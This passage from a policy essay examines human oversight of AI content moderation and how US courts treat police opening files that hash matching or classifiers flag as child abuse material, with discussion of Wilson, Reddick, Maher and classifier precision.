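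The rule doesn't state that a person must watch every disputed video. If users file 2,473 complaints, of which 475 concern harmful uploads, opening every item would expose staff to harmful material 475 times. Staff could settle some complaints from the user's explanation, the post's caption or a transcript, and open the video only when those leave doubt. But a manager who approves thousands of AI decisions without examining any would be hard to describe as supervising. Knowing how long staff spend on each decision and how many they change would help a regulator distinguish real supervision from a formality.

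People who report a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. These complaints can alert staff to harmful items that a classifier missed, which would help correct its errors. But they would also expose staff to more of the worst material than complaints about wrongful removal do.

### When American police need a warrant

In the United States, police may not need a warrant to open a file that a company's employee has already viewed. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. Police can generally repeat a private party's search without a warrant as long as they go no further.

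The Supreme Court developed this rule in cases about physical packages. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a company received boxes of film by mistake. Its employees saw labels suggesting that the films were obscene, but didn't play them. The Court ruled that federal agents needed a warrant to play them. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), delivery staff opened a damaged parcel and found bags of white powder. The Court ruled that agents could reopen the parcel without a warrant because they were virtually certain to find nothing else of importance.

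In 2021, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit applied the rule to automated detection in *United States v. Wilson*. Luke Wilson had attached four images to emails in his Google account. Google's software matched them to files that Google employees had viewed and classified as CSAM. Google sent the images in a report to the national clearinghouse without anyone opening Wilson's copies. The clearinghouse passed the report to an investigator, who opened the images without a warrant and used descriptions of them to obtain warrants for Wilson's account and home.

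The court ruled that the investigator had gone further than Google. Google's report gave only a general category for the images, so he learned what they showed by opening them. A Google employee had once viewed matching files, but this didn't help the government because that employee hadn't searched Wilson's files. The court vacated Wilson's federal conviction. A California appeals court had upheld the same search a year earlier, in a separate state prosecution of him.

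Other federal appeals courts are divided on the question. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Fifth Circuit allowed a detective to open files that Microsoft's software had matched to known CSAM, reasoning that he only confirmed what the match had already indicated. The Sixth Circuit reached a similar result in *United States v. Miller* (2020), where the defendant hadn't challenged the reliability of Google's matching. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth that the police needed a warrant, but let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

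The disagreement is partly about whether an accurate match can replace an employee's viewing. If the legal test is whether police will learn anything new, an extremely reliable match may be enough, as the Fifth and Sixth Circuits held. Under a test based on what the company actually examined, even a perfect match falls short, because it only indicates what the file contains, much like the label on a box of film.

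All four cases involved hash matches, and a classifier's judgment of a new image is much weaker evidence. A hash match means the file is almost certainly a copy of something a person has already examined. When a classifier flags a new image, it is possible that nobody at the company has ever seen it or a copy of it. If the classifier's precision were 49%, about half of the private files police opened would be lawful, and even at 99%, one in every hundred would be. The reasoning in *Reddick* and *Miller* therefore doesn't justify opening whatever a classifier flags, and a court that followed it would at least need to know the classifier's precision on similar files.

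Better validation can still help police get a warrant. They need probable cause, which the Supreme Court has described as a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. That standard is lower than virtual certainty, so flags from a well-tested classifier might help establish probable cause even if they wouldn't justify a search without a warrant on their own. The judge would need to know the classifier's precision for the kind of image at issue.

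*Wilson* gives companies a reason to have employees view files, though it doesn't require them to. If an employee has viewed a file, police can usually open it without delay. When the file is a hash match, viewing it adds almost nothing to the report's accuracy, so the employee is exposed to abuse material mainly for a legal reason. A company could reduce the harm by having an employee view only one or two files in a report of fifty, which would often give police enough evidence to seek a warrant for the rest.

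### Reports that nobody at the company has checked

Skipping the company's review also moves work to investigators. Suppose a platform reports all 19,490 items that its classifier flagged, and its staff have opened none of them. Under *Wilson*, police would need warrants covering all of them, and about half would turn out to be harmless. If staff opened every item before reporting it, they would be exposed to harmful material 9,500 times, and police would then view many of the same files. Unreviewed reports therefore spare the platform's moderators but create more legal work, lead to more searches of innocent people's files and slow investigations.

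The clearinghouse may not be able to filter these reports by opening the files itself. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit treated it as a governmental body or a government agent, so its staff may face the same constitutional limits as police.

The best-known study of how this works in practice is *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), by Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford. They interviewed people at platforms, at the clearinghouse and in law enforcement. Investigators said they received more reports than they could handle and had trouble telling which ones would lead to a child in danger. Many reports lacked basic information, and some didn't indicate whether an employee had viewed the file, which left investigators unsure whether they were allowed to open it.

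These interviews are good evidence of where the reporting system fails, but they don't provide an error rate for unreviewed AI reports. An investigator may call a report useless because the image is lawful, because the company left out the user's location, or because the file is a widely shared picture whose sender poses no immediate danger. Only the first of these is a classifier error. A correct report can also be useless if police can't open the file in time.

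Police could measure the difference by taking a random sample of reports and recording separately whether the image was illegal, whether an employee had viewed it, whether the report came from a hash match or a classifier, and whether it contained enough information to act on. They examine many of these files anyway, so the labels would require few extra exposures. If police sent the labels back to the platform, it could estimate its classifier's precision without its staff viewing the images. To avoid the bias that affects appeals, the sample would have to include reports that police would otherwise set aside, and investigators would need warrants for some of those.
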